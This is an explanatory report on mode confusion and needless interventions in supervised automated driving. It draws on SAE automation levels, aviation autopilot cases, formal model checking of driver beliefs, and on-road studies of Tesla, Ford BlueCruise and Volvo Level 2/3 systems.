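# Mode confusion and needless interventions in supervised automated driving, and whether driverless design removes them

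## Levels of automation, driving modes and the two kinds of error

In supervised automated driving, a car steers itself and controls its own speed for some or all of a trip while a person watches, ready to step in. Two errors recur. In mode confusion, the person misjudges what the car is currently doing, and so who is driving. In a needless intervention, a person or an onboard system takes over, brakes or shuts the car down although nothing would have gone wrong. Either error can end in a crash, and both are used to argue for cars that need no supervisor, on the grounds that removing the person also removes the person's errors.

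### Who drives at each level

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a typical human driver could). Each level divides three tasks between the human and the automation: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and acting as the fallback, which means dealing with the situation when the automation fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide these tasks as follows.

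| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | A person, after a request from the car |
| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car |

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. On certain mapped highways, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road and remains responsible for everything the car fails to detect. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the system in detail.

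At Level 3 the driver may look away. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover, and the driver must be able to notice the request in that time. SAE International calls this duty receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can hear a fire alarm without watching it. Few Level 3 cars are on the road. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The systems cost thousands of euros, work only in narrow conditions and leave the manufacturer liable while they are on. Hands-free Level 2 is spreading faster, so most supervisors will still have to watch the car even though it does nearly all the visible work of driving.

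At Level 4, nobody on board has to respond to anything. Waymo's robotaxis are the everyday example, used in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026). SAE International calls it driverless operation when an automated car runs empty or carries only passengers. A Level 4 car can still have a supervisor on board, because SAE International assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends the finished system to do. A prototype of a Level 4 system is therefore Level 4 even with a test driver at the wheel. The same car may also offer Level 2 on the motorway, Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 4 in a car park, and the driver's duties change with the level.

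Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels of automation because it acts only momentarily. It is still relevant here because it can brake when there is no need to.

### Who supervises

SAE International reserves the word "supervise" for drivers at Levels 1 and 2, but in ordinary use a supervisor is anyone responsible for watching an automated vehicle and intervening. A car's owner usually has no special training and supervises during ordinary trips. A safety driver is a company employee who sits at the wheel of a test vehicle to supervise it. An in-car monitor also works for the company but rides without the full set of driving controls, and may only be able to stop the car.

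In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle keeps control of its own movement. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and an assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes directly. Remote assistants respond to events and need not watch one car continuously, so they resemble help desk staff more than driving instructors. Their work is nevertheless becoming a recognised occupation. In August, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, issued guidance on training and assessing remote assistants (AVSC (2026)).

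### Modes, and how the problem came out of the cockpit

A mode is a state of the vehicle that determines which driving tasks the machine performs and how it responds to a given input. Simpler devices have modes too. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a viewer with a universal remote control whose phone rings during a film. The viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in its video-recorder mode and only the television mode has a mute function.

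Psychologists first studied such slips with word processors and similar devices, which do nothing until the user presses a key. Aviation made the problem harder. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) examined how airline pilots worked with the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. The system gave pilots at least five methods of changing altitude. It could also change mode without a direct command, for instance on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. Such indirect mode changes come from the machine's own logic or as a side effect of some other action. A pilot can therefore err by doing nothing, after failing to notice that the situation now calls for action. When the aircraft then does something the crew did not expect, researchers call it an "automation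 surprise".

Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger with the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore. In their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude previously entered. This input would have been routine at any other moment, but within that range it put the aircraft into "open descent" mode, in which the engines idled and the automation held the target speed by pitching the nose down. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

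They also put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight with many events chosen to test their understanding of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they left it on. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had just been following the standard procedure. Some of the pilots who made mistakes could describe the mode settings accurately afterwards, so they had the knowledge but failed to use it in time. Because the flight was designed to expose mistakes, the results can't be used to estimate how often pilots err on an ordinary flight, but they do show that professional training is not enough to rule the error out.

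The same trap exists in cars with far simpler automation. Asaf Degani was driving on a highway on a rainy night and set the cruise control at 40 mph. When the traffic sped up he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the system was on. No indicator reminded him. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down to a slow turn, and just below 40 mph the cruise control resumed and drove the car towards the intersection. He lost control, though luckily no other cars were there. As Andre and Degani point out, a driver with a perfect understanding of the system but no memory of the last few minutes could not have told from the switches which way the car would behave. (They establish this with a formal model of the system's states, a method that later researchers developed further.)

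Newer cars have more modes to lose track of. BlueCruise alone has two, hands-free and hands-required, and both are Level 2. According to the NTSB, the system switches automatically to hands-required mode if a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph. A driver who only meant to go faster must then hold the wheel. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode, but drivers who don't look at it may miss the change.

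Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active or what the active mode does. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, review definitions that separate general knowledge of a car's modes from knowledge of which one is active, and some authors use the term only when a driver understands the modes but is wrong about which one is active. The broader definition seems better for questions of safety, because a driver who correctly reads "Level 2" on the display but thinks it means the car will stop for anything is in just as much danger as one who mistakes the mode.

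Drivers may also not know that their car has a particular mode. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that, according to an equipment catalogue, come with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% believed it lacked lane-keeping assistance.

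### The driver who knows and looks away anyway

A driver can fail to supervise a car without being confused about its mode. Suppose a button starts a Level 3 mode in slow traffic and a Level 2 mode in fast traffic. Anna presses it in fast traffic, assumes she has Level 3 as usual, and starts answering email. She has mistaken the mode. Ben, in an identical car, knows that he is in Level 2 and should be watching the road, but he answers email too because he has driven this route for a year without incident. This is overreliance, which means monitoring a system too little, whatever the person believes about its mode.

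If a van has stopped in the lane ahead, Anna and Ben may have exactly the same crash, but the remedies differ. A clearer display might have saved Anna, whereas it would have shown Ben only what he already knew.

In real cases the two are hard to tell apart. Plum and Shi give the example of a driver who texts while using a Level 2 system. The driver may think the car has taken over the whole task, or may have decided that the message matters more. Correct behaviour does not prove understanding either, because a confused driver can do the right thing by luck. Crash investigators have the same difficulty, usually with less evidence. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford in hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The recorders showed that neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. The NTSB attributed the Ford driver's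 failure to respond to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and attributed the distraction to overreliance. The driver's inattention alone is not enough to classify such a crash as mode confusion.

### Interventions that nobody needed

Anna and Ben both failed to act when they should have. Supervisors and the car's own safety systems can also make the opposite error, intervening when there is no need.

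| | Intervention needed to avoid harm | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention made** | Correct intervention | False-positive intervention |
| **No intervention made** | Missed intervention | Uneventful driving |

A false-positive intervention, or needless intervention, takes one of four forms:

- A human takes over from automation that was coping.
- The car brakes for a hazard that does not exist or that posed no threat.
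- The car requests a takeover although it could have carried on.
- The car's self-check detects a fault that is absent or harmless, and shuts the automation down or stops the car.

Designers cannot simply reduce all of these, because doing so usually increases missed interventions. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and the San Antonio car was traveling faster than that. Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms, in which the sensors mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and about how sudden, needless braking would affect the traffic behind.

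Mode confusion can produce errors in either column of the table. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is monitoring the road will fail to intervene when needed. One who wrongly thinks the automation has switched off may take over needlessly, for example when the car was about to steer safely through a bend.

To call an intervention needless is to make a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a delivery van is nosing out of a side street. The automation might have braked half a second later, or it might not have detected the van. Once the driver has braked, nobody can tell which from the record of the road, so companies use counterfactual simulation, a computer replay of the event without the intervention. Even a reliable finding that the braking was unnecessary would not show that the driver was at fault, because braking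 may have been sensible given what the driver could see at the time. A needless intervention can also cause harm if the car behind is too close to stop.

### From an error to a crash

An error does damage only as part of a loss pathway, which is a sequence of events that leads from normal operation to a crash or other harm. Anna's began with a button press that started an unexpected mode, continued with her false belief and her email, and ended with a stopped van that neither she nor the car dealt with. She would have got home if any one of these steps had been missing.

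Driverless cars break such chains with the minimal risk manoeuvre. When the car cannot continue, it tries to make itself safe, usually by stopping. SAE International defines the resulting state, the "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In one of its examples, a Level 4 car with a failed system turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. The definition also covers a car that stops in its own lane. "Minimal" means the least risk available in the circumstances, which may still be high on a fast road with no shoulder.

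SAE International notes that designers of Level 4 vehicles may prevent users from taking over, to reduce crash risk. The reasoning is clear for some pathways. A passenger with no controls cannot grab the wheel needlessly, and Anna's false belief would matter little in a car that never relied on her. But a car with nobody inside can still brake for a shadow, get stuck in a live lane because of a faulty self-check, or receive bad advice from a remote worker. The case for removing the supervisor therefore depends on which pathways require a supervisor and which would exist anyway.

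## How a driver comes to hold a wrong belief about the active mode

Anna pressed a button, expected the mode it usually started, and noticed nothing afterwards that corrected her. Computer scientists analyse mistakes like hers by modelling both the car and the driver's understanding of it as machines that move from state to state. When Anna pressed the button, her understanding moved from "I am driving" to "the car is watching the road". Both machines receive the same events, such as button presses, pedal movements and changes in speed. A design allows mode confusion if some sequence of events can bring the two into states that differ in a way that matters.

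### The car and the driver's belief as two machines

A state machine has a set of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state after each event. Let *s* be the state of the car and *b* the driver's belief about it. When an event *e* occurs, the car moves to *f*(*s*, *e*) and the belief moves to *g*(*b*, *e*). The analyst decides which pairs (*s*, *b*) agree. Mode confusion is possible if a pair that does not agree is reachable, meaning that some sequence of events leads to it from the starting pair.

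A driver's belief about what the car is doing can be much simpler than the car's control logic and still match how the car behaves. Adaptive cruise control has one state for holding a set speed on an open road and another for keeping a set gap behind a slower vehicle. A driver can treat both as "it's handling the speed" without losing any important information.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give an exact standard for when a user's belief agrees with a machine's behaviour. In behaviour that matters for safety, the machine must never do anything the user has ruled out or fail to do anything the user is counting on. The belief may allow for more than the machine does, so a user can be vague without being confused. Someone who knows that the machine may react now or in half a second will not be surprised by either.

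Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, treat an indirect mode change as a choice that the machine makes internally, out of the user's sight. A user who expects such choices has to keep every possible outcome in mind until a visible event shows which one occurred. If no such event comes for a long time, the possibilities multiply and the user loses track of them.

A user's belief about which mode a machine is in can also be wrong long before anyone notices. In one small example, the belief becomes wrong at the second input, but the machine's outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth. Similarly, on a drive in the rain, Degani was wrong about the cruise control for miles and found out on the exit ramp.

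### How a program searches for confusion

Once both machines are written down, a computer can check every pair they can reach. This is a form of model checking, a technique that engineers developed for testing hardware and communication protocols. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied it to an autopilot. The search goes roughly as follows:

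1. Start with the pair of starting states.
2. Check whether the pair agrees. If it does not, stop and report the events that led to it.
3. If it does agree, apply every event that could happen next, and add any new pairs to the list of pairs to check.
4. Repeat until the list is empty. No sequence of events can then confuse a user with this belief.

The search always ends because the number of pairs is finite. That number can be very large, but Rushby considered tens of millions of states routine even then. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than any state machine does, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

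Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed the "capture" function that would level the aircraft off. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level it off. This was an indirect mode change, and it disarmed the capture function because levelling off had begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. That input took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and with the capture function disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that might have been assigned to another aircraft.

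The display changed when the autopilot changed modes, but nobody can read a display and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. A few seconds earlier, the same adjustment would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet.

To model this, Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its current mode (climbing or levelling) and whether capture was armed. He gave the pilot a single yes-or-no belief about whether the climb would stop at the selected altitude. The program found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds, as a sequence of three events (arm the capture, approach the altitude, select a climb rate).

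Repairing the design led to new surprises. Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, had proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft was level. Rushby put this change into his model, and the program found that a pilot who paused the climb at a lower altitude would now disarm the capture without meaning to. He undid that part of the repair, and the program found another surprise, in which the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the capture but the aircraft was already levelling off and continued to do so. The program found no more surprises after he made the autopilot ignore that second press. The final model had seven reachable states. If repairs to a system that small can cause new surprises, designers of larger ones probably shouldn't trust their own inspection.

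Rushby did not know how closely his model matched the real autopilot, so the result demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about the aircraft.

Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar method, which describes the machine and the user separately and then combines the descriptions. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Degani and Heymann search the combination for three problems, which they call error, blocking and augmenting states. In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user's model is in another. In a blocking state, the user can trigger a change that the user's model lacks. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make, so the user presses a button and waits for it in vain.

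### Three sources of a false belief

A driver who knows all the modes and the rules for moving between them can still be wrong about the active mode after missing an event. Bredereke and Lankenau account for this by including the user's senses in the model, so that the program compares what the user perceives with what the user expects. They tried it on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair in Bremen that its user steers with a joystick while software brakes and detours around obstacles. When the chair turns, its back swings outwards and may come close to something behind the user's head. The software then changes to its avoidance mode, and the chair stops or swerves for no reason the user can see. Understanding the software better would not have revealed the obstacle. Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a light that comes on whenever the avoidance software is in control.

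**The driver may not know that a mode exists.** No display can help much then, because the driver does not know what the symbol refers to. In an extreme case, some owners surveyed by Mohammad and colleagues did not know that their cars had lane-keeping assistance. More subtly, a driver may know that a mode exists but be wrong about what it does. For example, the user of the Rolland wheelchair believed that its wheels always straightened when it stopped, but he could turn them while it was stationary. This matters in a tight space, where he may need full steering lock before the chair moves.

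Mode confusion can arise when one input has different effects in different modes. Bredereke and Lankenau describe a cordless phone that answers a call when its owner lifts it from the cradle. If the phone is lying on a table, the owner has to press a button to answer. Pressing that button after lifting the phone from the cradle hangs up on the caller, and an owner who knows both rules may still do it out of habit. The design creates this risk, but it does harm only when the user also loses track of which mode is active. Of the sources of mode confusion, this is the one designers can remove most completely, by making the input do the same thing in every mode.

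These three causes often occur together. In the captain's case, the same adjustment had different effects before and after the autopilot began to level off, and he had not noticed the change. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because each calls for a different remedy. A driver who misses a mode change needs a better signal, a driver who doesn't know about a mode needs better teaching, and a machine that responds inconsistently to the same input needs to be redesigned.

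### A worked example with Ford BlueCruise

BlueCruise is simple enough to analyse by hand. According to the NTSB, it switches from hands-free to hands-required mode above 80 mph, and hands-required mode is not limited to mapped highways and allows a cruising speed of up to 113 mph. A camera checks the driver's gaze in both modes. In hands-required mode, the car also measures the driver's turning force on the steering wheel, and if it detects none for 15 seconds, it shows the first of a series of escalating alerts. To start either mode, the driver must be looking ahead with a hand on the wheel, and the car must be centred between visible lane markings.

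Both modes combine adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and a driver can also use cruise control alone. That gives four states:

| State of the car | Who controls speed? | Who steers? | May the driver let go of the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Driver | No |
| Cruise control only | Car | Driver | No |
| Hands-required | Car | Car | No |
| Hands-free | Car | Car | Yes |

In all four the driver has to watch the road.

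Carl, a driver invented for illustration, thinks of BlueCruise as only "on" or "off", though real users may know much more. When the system is off, he does all the driving. He thinks that when it is on, the car steers and controls its speed, and he may take his hands off the wheel. He watches the road, so overreliance is not his problem.

Two simplifying assumptions are needed. The first is that on a mapped highway Carl can go straight from off to hands-free with one press of a button. The second concerns lane markings, which BlueCruise needs on both sides of the car to stay engaged: assume that if they disappear, the car stops steering but leaves cruise control on. The search then produces these pairs:

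| Event | Car | Carl's belief | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off | Yes |
| Carl presses the button at 70 mph | Hands-free | On | Yes |
| From there, he accelerates past 80 mph to overtake a lorry | Hands-required | On | No, he thinks he may let go |
| Or, from hands-free, the lane markings disappear | Cruise control only | On | No, he thinks the car is steering |

The car's four states and Carl's two make eight pairs. These events can produce four of them. Two of those four are confusions, and each takes only two events to reach. In both, Carl's belief stays the same because his model has no state for the car's new mode. The change past 80 mph is an indirect mode change because Carl's request for more speed also changed his duties.

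The two confusions are not equally dangerous. After overtaking the lorry, Carl wrongly thinks he can keep his hands off the wheel, but the car is still steering and will soon prompt him to hold it. When the lane markings disappear, nobody is steering. The search program only reports that the driver's believed mode differs from the actual one, so an analyst has to judge how dangerous each confusion is.

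There is some evidence of how the milder confusion works in practice. Ford's data from the trip that ended in the San Antonio crash covers about ten minutes and stops five and a half minutes before the impact. In that time the car alerted the driver twice to put his hands on the wheel, both times as it changed from hands-free to hands-required, and detected his hands within two seconds each time. The alert worked, but his responses don't show that he understood the modes, because Carl would have obeyed the alert just as promptly and been puzzled by it.

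Investigators also cannot always tell how such a change came about. A second Ford data programme recorded several mode changes on the same trip, but its data do not distinguish changes the driver made from those the system made, so investigators cannot use such records to count indirect mode changes.

The table of states suggests that Carl could not get by with a better two-state belief. The answer to "Who controls speed?" differs between off and cruise-control-only, the answer to "Who steers?" differs between cruise-control-only and hands-required, and the answer to "May I let go?" differs between hands-required and hands-free. He needs all four states to answer all three questions correctly. Rushby proposed measuring how much a design demands of its operator by the size of the smallest adequate mental model. Beyond these four states, BlueCruise drivers can switch automatic emergency braking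 on or off and choose whether cruise control follows the posted speed limit, so each of the three states in which the car controls its speed comes in four versions. The differences affect what the car will do in an emergency or a work zone.

Suppose somebody explains hands-required mode to Carl, including the rule that the car switches to it above 80 mph. He can now work out that the mode has changed, but only if he notices his speed, and he is busy with the lorry. He could still wrongly believe he is in hands-free mode, now because he missed the change rather than because he didn't know the other mode existed. The accelerator also still affects the mode inconsistently, since going from 70 to 75 mph leaves him in hands-free mode, while going from 78 to 83 mph does not.

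The icon on the instrument panel would correct Carl's belief if he looked at it. Rushby tested a similar remedy on his imaginary pilot. He first made the pilot forgetful by adding a rule, named "whoops", that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and the program found numerous errors. He then added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. With this check, the pilot correctly predicted the result of everything he did. The same habit wouldn't save Carl, because his error is to leave his hands in his lap. A rule to look before acting doesn't help someone who isn't about to act, so the car has to prompt him.

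### What the method misses

A search that finds no mode confusions proves their absence only for the driver whose beliefs were modelled. In the wheelchair study, Bredereke and Lankenau modelled the beliefs of Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair, Rolland, extensively. Their program compared his beliefs with the chair's actual behaviour across around 100,000 states and found two confusions that were new to both of them. One was his mistake about steering at a standstill, which they fixed by correcting his belief. After the other fixes, the program found no further confusions, but Bredereke and Lankenau note that the proof holds only for this user and only until his beliefs change.

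A driver's beliefs about the modes change as the driver learns, forgets and simplifies. Drivers also concentrate on whatever part of their knowledge seems relevant to the task, and they may describe one belief in an interview and act on another. Someone who picks up a hire car at an airport may have no settled model of its modes and might be making one up from the icons as they appear, so a fixed model would describe that driver's beliefs poorly.

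Rushby's defence, which Bredereke and Lankenau adopt, is that the exact mental model often does not matter, because most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible model would fit them. This is convincing for the autopilot, where a sensible belief misled the captain. It is weaker for Carl, because BlueCruise's rules can be stated in a few lines and his problem was that he never learned them.

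Attention is harder to model. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover an operator who is overloaded or who fails to recall the right model. His "whoops" rule makes the pilot forget without any cause, so forgetting is as likely after one second as after ten miles, and no more likely when the pilot is tired. The rule can show that a lapse would be dangerous, but not how often to expect one. Bredereke and Lankenau summarise a further objection from two psychologically minded critics, Hourizi and Johnson, that people tend to look for signs confirming the mode they already believe in and to overlook the rest. Bredereke and Lankenau answer that this is simply faulty observation, which their model can represent. That seems right, but including faulty observation in a model is not enough to predict it.

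The method can also report problems that hardly matter. The second new confusion with Rolland arose because a user feels the joystick at once but senses the chair's acceleration a little later, so he can issue another command before feeling the effect of the first. The program was correct to report this, but the delay is harmless at 6 km/h.

In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) tried to include some of the missing psychology in a model of vehicles travelling in a convoy with adaptive cruise control. The modelled driver grows tired with time at the wheel and with difficult terrain. Reaction time depends on this fatigue and on how the driver gives commands, for instance by speech or joystick. The program then checks whether the gap to the vehicle in front is always long enough to stop in.

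The researchers took their figures from published experiments, but found none that showed how the factors combine. So they wrote several candidate formulas and had the program try them all. If the convoy is safe under every formula, the choice among them does not matter. This is a clever way to handle the uncertainty, but it covers only the formulas they included, and their tool searches only a limited number of steps ahead. They also did not try to validate the driver model, so experiments are still needed to find out whether a real display confuses real people.

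### Redesigned cruise control, tested on drivers

Cruise control has been analysed this way more than most car systems. In *Automated driving aids* (2013), Heymann and Degani extended their formal models to adaptive cruise control and lane centring and suggested accompanying displays, but did not test the displays on drivers. Eom and Lee (2015) used both a state machine model and a driving simulator in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*.

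They began with the six states of a typical system:

- off
- armed, when the driver has switched the system on but not yet set a speed
- cancelled, when the driver has interrupted it, for example by braking
- override, while the driver is pressing the accelerator
- speed control
- gap control

Designers usually group such states into fewer displayed modes. Eom and Lee's test for whether two states can share a display follows Degani and Heymann. The driver must be able to take the same actions in both states, and each action must lead from both to states that can also share a display.

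A common design fails this test because it shows armed and cancelled as a single "standby" mode. Pressing "resume" in the cancelled state restarts the cruise control, but in the armed state it does nothing, because there is no earlier speed to resume. A driver who presses it in the armed state may believe that the system is now on. If another car then cuts in ahead, the driver waits for the system to slow the car, but it doesn't.

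A designer can fix this in two ways. One is to keep the machine and show more modes, so that every difference in behaviour is visible. Eom and Lee built a version like this with five modes: off, armed, cancelled, override and active. The other is to change the machine until a simple display is accurate. Eom and Lee's other version has three modes: off, cancelled and active. Switching the system on starts it at once, which removes the armed state. Pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as braking does, which removes the override state.

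Forty people aged 20 to 65, most of them with little experience of cruise control, drove both versions and a conventional four-mode design in a simulator, in varying orders so that practice would not favour one design. The route contained ten events, such as a car cutting in, a red light or a construction sign. After each event the experimenter paused the simulation, covered the display and asked which mode the system was in and why the driver thought so. The experimenter then uncovered the display and asked again, to test whether drivers had kept track of events without the display and whether seeing it could correct a mistake.

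The rate of mode confusion differed significantly between the three-mode version and each of the others. Eom and Lee concluded that changing the machine had produced a safer, more effective and more compact interface than adding modes to the display. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues had found that the five-mode version caused less confusion than a conventional three-mode design, so displaying more modes does help, but less than giving the system fewer modes.

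A driver who guesses among three modes will be right more often than one who guesses among five, so some of the advantage may come from having fewer answers to choose from. The experimenter also explained the modes and states in detail beforehand, so the study tests whether informed drivers can keep track of the system and provides little evidence about owners who never read the manual.

Eom and Lee also review an experiment by Furukawa and colleagues on a cruise control with separate low-speed and high-speed modes. A clear display greatly reduced confusion. Drivers were also more aware of the mode when the two speed ranges overlapped, possibly because an overlap lets them choose when to change mode, whereas at a sharp boundary the system can change it for them. BlueCruise has a sharp boundary at 80 mph for drivers in hands-free mode who want to go faster.

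The three-mode design would have prevented Degani's scare on the exit ramp. His cruise control would have switched off when he pressed the accelerator, and ten miles later the car would have coasted as he expected. But a driver used to the conventional system might press the accelerator briefly to overtake, lift off, and expect cruise control to resume when it is off. For the same problem in aviation, Rushby suggested comparing the mental model that suits one aircraft with how another aircraft behaves, then training pilots on the differences when they change types. Car owners face a similar change when they borrow a car, but they get no training on the differences.

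## How often drivers mistake the mode, and how this is measured

Researchers who ride along with drivers on public roads often see them mistake which mode the car is in. Four road studies, with 50 drivers in total, all recorded this error. They show what it looks like outside a simulator, though in at least two of them each driver drove for less than an hour.

### Drivers who thought the car was steering

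In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Each drive took about 40 minutes, for a total of roughly eight hours. The researchers counted a mode confusion when a driver said the car was in one mode and it was in another. They recorded five, involving four drivers, and report that each time the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. The causes included failing to engage it properly, switching it off by accidentally pushing the wheel, and misreading the display.

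One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and let both hands hover beside the wheel. A small touch then switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing, so nobody was steering. When the car missed the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 drivers in a Level 2 car in ordinary traffic on a public highway. Several times a driver believed the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a review and test programme for the Dutch road authority, point out that these drivers often discovered the mistake because a researcher told them or the car did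 something unexpected. One man realised only when he had to steer, and then saw that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing.

In the remaining study, the researcher M. R. Endsley kept a record of her own driving in a Model S over six months. Mode confusion was the problem she met most often, and she blamed the layout of the controls. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, so several times she meant to signal a lane change and the car sped up instead. Her experience weakens the objection that the drivers in the other studies were beginners who would soon have learned. But the study covers only one driver, who was looking for problems.

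Van der Ploeg and colleagues add that none of the confusions in these three studies led to a hazard. This is only mildly reassuring, because two of the studies had researchers watching the driver, and in Banks's car a safety driver sat in the passenger seat with access to an emergency stop.

### Two levels of automation in one car

A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 gives its driver more modes to confuse. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied 16 people in such a car on a city highway in Gothenburg. The car was a Volvo with a working Level 2 system. A second driver hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car, a method called Wizard of Oz. All the participants commuted by car daily and were used to adaptive cruise control.

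The drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel in Level 2 but not in Level 3. Level 3 was available for about eight minutes in each direction, and the car always returned to manual driving when Level 3 ended. Before the drive, a researcher explained the two systems roughly as a dealer might when handing over a new car.

| What drivers did | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
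| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know which mode they were in after leaving Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

The drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident had pressed a pedal. After a while they noticed from the display that it was off, but they couldn't work out why, and they did it again. One of them said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

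The confusion after Level 3 seems the most worrying, because a driver who wrongly expects help with steering has very little time to notice the mistake. All three cases came at a first takeover request. Two of the three drivers had reasonably but wrongly expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3 began. Three drivers out of 16 is 19%, but with such a small group the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 43%, even if the 16 had been a random sample of drivers.

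It is harder to interpret why drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have misunderstood the instructions, been testing the system (in two of the 11 cases the hands stayed hovering by the wheel), or thought they were in Level 3. A few minutes of Level 3 may also have raised their trust in the whole car, so that they carried the habit over to Level 2 even though they knew which mode they were in. Some of these drivers may therefore have mistaken the mode while others knew it, and the video doesn't show which drivers were which.

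Kim and colleagues classify 26 events as mode confusion. In 12 of them, drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, which is overly cautious but does no obvious harm. The total therefore overstates the danger.

The drivers also tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where the car did not offer it. Kim and colleagues attribute these attempts to four drivers in their text but to 15 in their table, so the number of attempts is safer to use than the number of drivers.

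The Gothenburg study did not test whether its drivers would have made fewer mistakes in a car with Level 2 alone. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Feldhütter and others in which drivers who alternated between partial and conditional automation made more mode errors than drivers who had only partial automation. Such comparisons are more useful than raw counts, because whatever inflates the errors in an experiment should inflate them in both conditions.

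### Beliefs that drivers bring with them

In *Mind Over Matter*, the same team (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) investigated where the errors came from. They appear to have analysed the same 16 drives, so their figures are not additional evidence. They identified each error on video and compared what the driver was saying at that moment with an interview after the drive. They then assigned the error to one main source: what the driver thought the system was for, what the driver had heard about such systems, experience with the driver's own car, or trust in the car in that situation. They did not count deliberate experiments, such as accelerating to see what would happen, as errors.

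The researchers found 64 errors, of which 25 were mode confusions by eight drivers. They traced 24 of the 25 to a misunderstanding of what the two systems were for. Another 37 were actions the situation did not call for, typically attempts to switch on Level 3 in the wrong place. They traced nearly all of these to the other three sources of error. One driver had read about such systems and thought Level 3 would work well in the city. Another said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere," despite being told the opposite in the briefing.

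Each participant drove with two different displays, one in each direction. An earlier study had shown that the first display could mislead drivers, so the researchers designed the second to be clearer. There were 10 confusions with the first display and 15 with the second. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers' preconceptions matter more than the display, and that no display can fully solve the problem.

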